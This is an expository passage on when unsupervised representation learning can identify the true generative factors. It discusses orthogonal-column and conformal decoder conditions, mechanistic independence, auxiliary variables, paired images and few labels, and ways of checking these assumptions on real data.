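Varying the disc's hue breaks the conformal condition. Hue affects the disc's whole area, while position and size affect only its edge. The area grows faster with the radius than the edge does, so the relative strength of these effects depends on the radius. If all hues are equally bright, the effects of position, size and hue are still perpendicular, so the weaker condition of orthogonal columns still holds.

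Gresele and colleagues justify this condition with the example of several people speaking in a room with microphones. Each speaker's position affects the recordings, and nobody arranges the positions to suit one another. They express this lack of coordination as orthogonality between the columns of the Jacobian.

Orthogonal columns do not always identify the factors. If the data form a standard Gaussian cloud in the plane, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, but so are the distance from the centre and the angle, and both pairs give a decoder with orthogonal columns. Buchholz and colleagues build similar false solutions for every smooth distribution that is symmetric under rotation. They regard these as exceptional, partly because polar coordinates are not unique at the centre, where every angle gives the same point.

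In the other cases, they conjecture that orthogonal columns usually identify the factors, but they proved only a local result. Suppose that we know the decoder at the start, that it then changes smoothly over time, and that we always know it near the edges of the factors' ranges. If its columns stay orthogonal, the images determine it at every later time. Without orthogonality this is false, because we could rotate the points in a ball in the middle of the cube of factor values by an angle that shrinks to zero at the ball's surface. This mixes the factors inside the ball but leaves their uniform distribution and the edges of the cube unchanged.

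The table compares four conditions for three independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian.

| Condition on the decoder | Equations for the Jacobian at each point | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves volume | 1 | No |
| Orthogonal columns | 3 | Proved locally |
| Conformal | 5 | Yes |
| Local isometry | 6 | Yes |

### Orthogonal columns with every combination of factor values

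Simon and colleagues proved in 2026 that decoders with orthogonal columns identify the factors globally under some further conditions. One proposition covers independent factors and another dependent ones. Both require a smooth, invertible decoder, and in both the factors are recovered up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

For independent factors, at most one can be Gaussian. In addition, as any factor approaches the end of its range, the image the decoder produces must not go to infinity or stop depending on another factor. This second condition holds automatically when the ranges are bounded.

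The condition on Gaussians does not apply to dependent factors, but every factor must have a bounded range and every combination of values must be possible. This requirement is close to the factorised support of Roth and colleagues, and independent factors with bounded ranges always meet it.

The proofs compare two decoders, f and g, that produce the same images. Let h be the map from g's latent vector to f's. Because both decoders have orthogonal columns, its Jacobian has the form

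$$J_h(u)=D_f(h(u))^{-1}\,R(u)\,D_g(u)$$

where D_f and D_g are diagonal matrices of column lengths and R(u) is an orthogonal matrix. If R only reorders the coordinates and changes their signs, the two codes agree. For factors that can take every combination of values, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1, so that the latent vectors fill a cube. The map h then sends the cube to itself and faces to faces.
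2. On a face, this forces one row and one column of R to have a single non-zero entry.
3. An edge of the cube belongs to all but one of the pairs of opposite faces, so along an edge every row has a single non-zero entry. R cannot jump from one such matrix to another, so it is constant there.
4. At a corner, R therefore does not change along any of the edges that meet there. An additional assumption extends this to all directions, and because the functions are analytic (determined everywhere by their derivatives at one point), R is constant throughout the cube.

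The additional assumption is that two decoders' directions cannot differ in a way that appears only when several factors vary together. Without it, the edges would not rule out a rival decoder whose directions turned only inside the cube. The assumption therefore supplies much of what the local result of Buchholz and colleagues does not establish.

The rotation in the impossibility proof already fails at the boundary. If position and size are uniform between 0 and 1, both mixed codes approach 1 as the position approaches 1, whatever the size. The map therefore sends the whole right-hand edge of the square to one corner. A decoder for the mixed codes would have to map that corner back to the whole edge, which a regular decoder cannot do.

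#### Why the combinations matter

If factors may be dependent and some combinations of them may be missing, orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian are not enough to identify the factors. Simon and colleagues show this with a decoder that returns its input unchanged. Its Jacobian has orthogonal columns, and it fits any data set if the latent distribution equals the data distribution. The observed variables in any data set would then count as its true factors.

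The other example is the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns. On a rectangular field, every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so the condition selects horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select distance and angle. The theorem recovers the coordinates in which the data fill a box, which may not be the ones a person would choose.

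The condition demands a lot of a data set, as the example of altitude and temperature shows. Simon and colleagues argue that high altitude and high temperature can occur together, as in a heated room on a mountain. But with a correlation of −0.8, fewer than one photograph in 10,000 would show a place more than one standard deviation above average in both, compared with about 250 if the factors were independent. The proof depends on the corners of the cube, so a finite sample may contain almost none of the images it needs.

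#### The experiment with 720 flows

Simon and colleagues tested the propositions on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were either independent and uniform or strongly dependent, and the true decoder was either conformal or a more general map with orthogonal columns. For each of these 12 settings, they trained 30 normalising flows with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns and 30 without it, 720 models in total.

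All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but the ones without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly. For six independent factors, the average correlation with the true factors was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it. Results were about as good for dependent factors.

The dependent data were easier than most natural data would be. To make every combination of factor values possible, Simon and colleagues typically drew a quarter of the samples from a uniform distribution over the whole cube. The experiment therefore shows that dependence alone does little harm, but not what happens when some combinations are extremely rare.

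Some flows with the penalty also failed, especially with nine factors. Training sometimes folded the latent region onto itself, which gave a high likelihood but broke the conditions of the theorem. An extra loss that keeps points near the boundary in place helped, but it requires some knowledge of the region's shape. The penalty also requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

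#### Does this refute the impossibility theorem?

Simon and colleagues rely on both kinds of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues had called for, although they present their result as a challenge to the impossibility theorem. They restrict the model by assuming orthogonal columns, and the data by requiring that every combination can occur.

Under these conditions, no rival decoder with different factors belongs to the same restricted class, but one cannot tell from the images whether the true decoder does. Horan and colleagues likewise say that their result does not contradict the theorem.

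The 2026 paper weakens a common reading of the theorem, which is that unsupervised disentanglement needs either labels or very specific knowledge about the data. Orthogonal columns are a general condition, and the proof for dependent factors does not use statistical independence.

### Mechanistic independence

Matthes and colleagues place all their conditions on how the factors act on the observed variables. Their strictest condition is that different factors affect different pixels. Suppose a picture contains two discs, and moving each one changes a separate set of 40 pixels. The Jacobian for the two positions then has 80 non-zero entries. If a rotation mixes the positions, each dimension of the code moves both discs, and the Jacobian has 160 non-zero entries. The rotation therefore breaks the condition even if it leaves the distribution of the latent vectors unchanged.

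A weaker condition, the sparsity gap, allows overlap but requires the true factors to give fewer non-zero entries than any code that mixes them. Suppose each disc affects 40 pixels and the two discs share 10 of them. The best mixed code keeps one position and replaces the other with a mixture whose effects cancel on the shared pixels. That mixture changes 60 pixels, so the mixed code has 100 non-zero entries and the true code has only 80. If the discs share 30 pixels, the mixture could change only 20, which gives a total of 60, and the condition fails. For factors with one dimension each, Matthes and colleagues note that the condition can fail only when more than half of the affected pixels are shared.

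They also consider two other conditions:

- **Partial overlap:** The set of pixels that one factor affects must not contain the set that another affects. An object visible only through its reflection can break this.
- **Additive effects:** The image must be a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. Shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects generally break this.

Under each condition, together with some technical requirements, the images determine the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation within each factor. A factor here can have several dimensions. For example, the conditions on overlap can separate one disc from another, but they leave each disc's position and size together in one factor, because both change the pixels along the disc's edge.

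The factors can have almost any distribution, and they may be dependent. Their possible combinations must form an open, connected region without holes, and the region must stay connected when any one factor is fixed. A narrow band of altitudes and temperatures would qualify, although it lacks the corners that Simon and colleagues require. Matthes and colleagues point out that orthogonal columns alone are too weak a condition to recover the factors. Without an assumption about the distribution, even local isometry recovers them only up to an unknown linear map and shift.

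In their experiment, they trained autoencoders on synthetic data with two, three or five blocks of factors and penalised decoders in which several blocks affected the same output. They used this penalty in place of the sparsity gap, which is too hard to optimise directly. The penalty worked when the blocks overlapped little, but with more overlap, training more often ended in a poor solution.

### Auxiliary variables, pairs and labels

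A learner that has more than unlabelled images can recover the factors without restricting the decoder. One option is to record a variable u with each image, such as its class or the time it was taken. The factors must be independent among images with the same value of u, and their distributions must vary enough as u changes.

Suppose the disc images come from two videos, and position and size are Gaussian in both. Position has a standard deviation of 2 and size a standard deviation of 1 in the first video, and these are swapped in the second. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, the two resulting codes have a correlation of 0.6 in the first video and −0.6 in the second. The correlation is zero when the videos are pooled. Within each video, however, the only rotations that give independent codes are those that return the original factors, up to order and sign. The 45-degree rotation would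 keep the factors independent under a single Gaussian distribution with equal variances, but it does not in either of these videos.

Khemakhem and colleagues used this idea in their identifiable VAE in 2020. The model replaces the usual prior with one whose dimensions are independent given u (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*). Ganguli and colleagues also report that the model can ignore the images, which leaves its latent variables uninformative despite the guarantee.

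Aux-VAE is for scientific data in which researchers know some of the factors, such as the mass of a galaxy. It assigns one latent dimension to each known factor and sets that dimension's prior to a narrow Gaussian around the known value. With 10,000 images, the prior's standard deviation is 0.01. Penalties discourage the other dimensions from depending on the known factors. Those dimensions may stay entangled with one another, so the model separates only the factors that researchers have measured.

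#### Pairs of images

Pairs of images that share some factors can replace the additional variable. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions, such pairs identify every factor up to order and rescaling, even if the learner is not told which factors they share. For example, pairs that share position and size separate those two factors from hue, and pairs that share size and hue separate those two from position. Together, the two kinds of pair isolate all three factors.

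A rotated code cannot keep a shared factor fixed. For example, two discs at position 0.9 with sizes 0.5 and 0.9 have mixed codes of (0.82, 0.82) and (0.50, 0.97). Only the size differs, but both dimensions of the code change, whereas a correct code would keep one constant. Träuble and colleagues found that many models trained on pairs with a shared factor separated the factors perfectly, even when the factors were strongly correlated.

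#### A few labels

The number of labels needed depends on what the other assumptions leave undetermined. If local isometry has fixed the latent vector up to a linear map and a shift, there are 110 unknown numbers for ten factors. Each fully labelled image gives ten equations, so 11 suitable images are enough if there is no noise. Labels also work when several factors are Gaussian, a case linear ICA cannot handle.

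With an unrestricted decoder, no finite number of labels is enough to recover the factors, because we can always choose a small ball of factor values that contains no labelled image and rotate its inside as before. This leaves every label correct and the distribution of the images unchanged. Trained networks are usually smoother than such a decoder. With 100 labels, Träuble and colleagues largely separated moderately correlated factors, but even with 10,000 they did not fully separate strongly correlated ones.

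### Checking the conditions on real data

Linear mixing is one of the easier conditions to test. If no linear transformation makes the outputs independent, the data do not come from a linear mixture of independent factors. Unrestricted mixing cannot be tested this way, because the Darmois construction produces independent outputs from any data.

Horan and colleagues partially test local isometry by comparing the distances between nearby images with the distances between their latent vectors, after choosing the best scale for each latent dimension. The correlation was 0.68 for the nearly perfect code of the cat images and 0.12 for the entangled autoencoder. They use this score to choose the number of neighbours, which requires no labels. But even the code that worked scored far below one, so there is no obvious threshold for passing. They also note that any smooth set of images can be approximated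 arbitrarily well by one with an isometric code, so a high score does not show that the coordinates are the true factors.

It is harder to test whether the columns are orthogonal, because we can compute them for a fitted decoder but not for the true one. A fitted decoder with orthogonal columns is weak evidence that the true decoder has them, since any smooth two-dimensional surface has infinitely many orthogonal coordinate systems around each point. Simon and colleagues accept this and treat the condition as part of the definition of a factor rather than as a property to verify in a data set.

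This definition does not fit every set of factors. Suppose someone generates discs by choosing the left edge and the radius independently. These factors fill a box, but their effects on the image are not perpendicular. The centre and the radius have perpendicular effects, but they do not fill a box because a large disc cannot have its centre near the left limit. Neither description meets both conditions, so the theorem does not apply.

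We can check whether a learned code fills a box, but an empty corner might mean that a combination of factor values is impossible or rare, or that the code mixes the factors. Researchers can tell which explanation is right only if they can produce the missing combination or know enough about how the data arose.

The evidence for assumptions about pairs and additional variables comes mostly from how the data was collected. A photographer who moves only the lamp between two shots knows that the other factors stayed the same. Two frames of a video give less certainty, since several things may have moved.

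Researchers can also train a model several times and compare the results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement between training runs from agreement with the true factors. Comparing runs can reveal an unstable method but cannot confirm a correct one, because the same bias can lead every run to the same wrong code.

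Nelson and colleagues make further assumptions about how the data arose, which let them go from the first kind of agreement to the second by applying linear ICA to a trained model's latent vectors. On synthetic benchmarks, this gave an ordinary autoencoder state-of-the-art disentanglement. In a large model of cell microscopy images, it separated biological differences from differences between experimental batches and substantially improved generalisation. Laboratories normally record each image's batch, so they can check that part of the separation directly.
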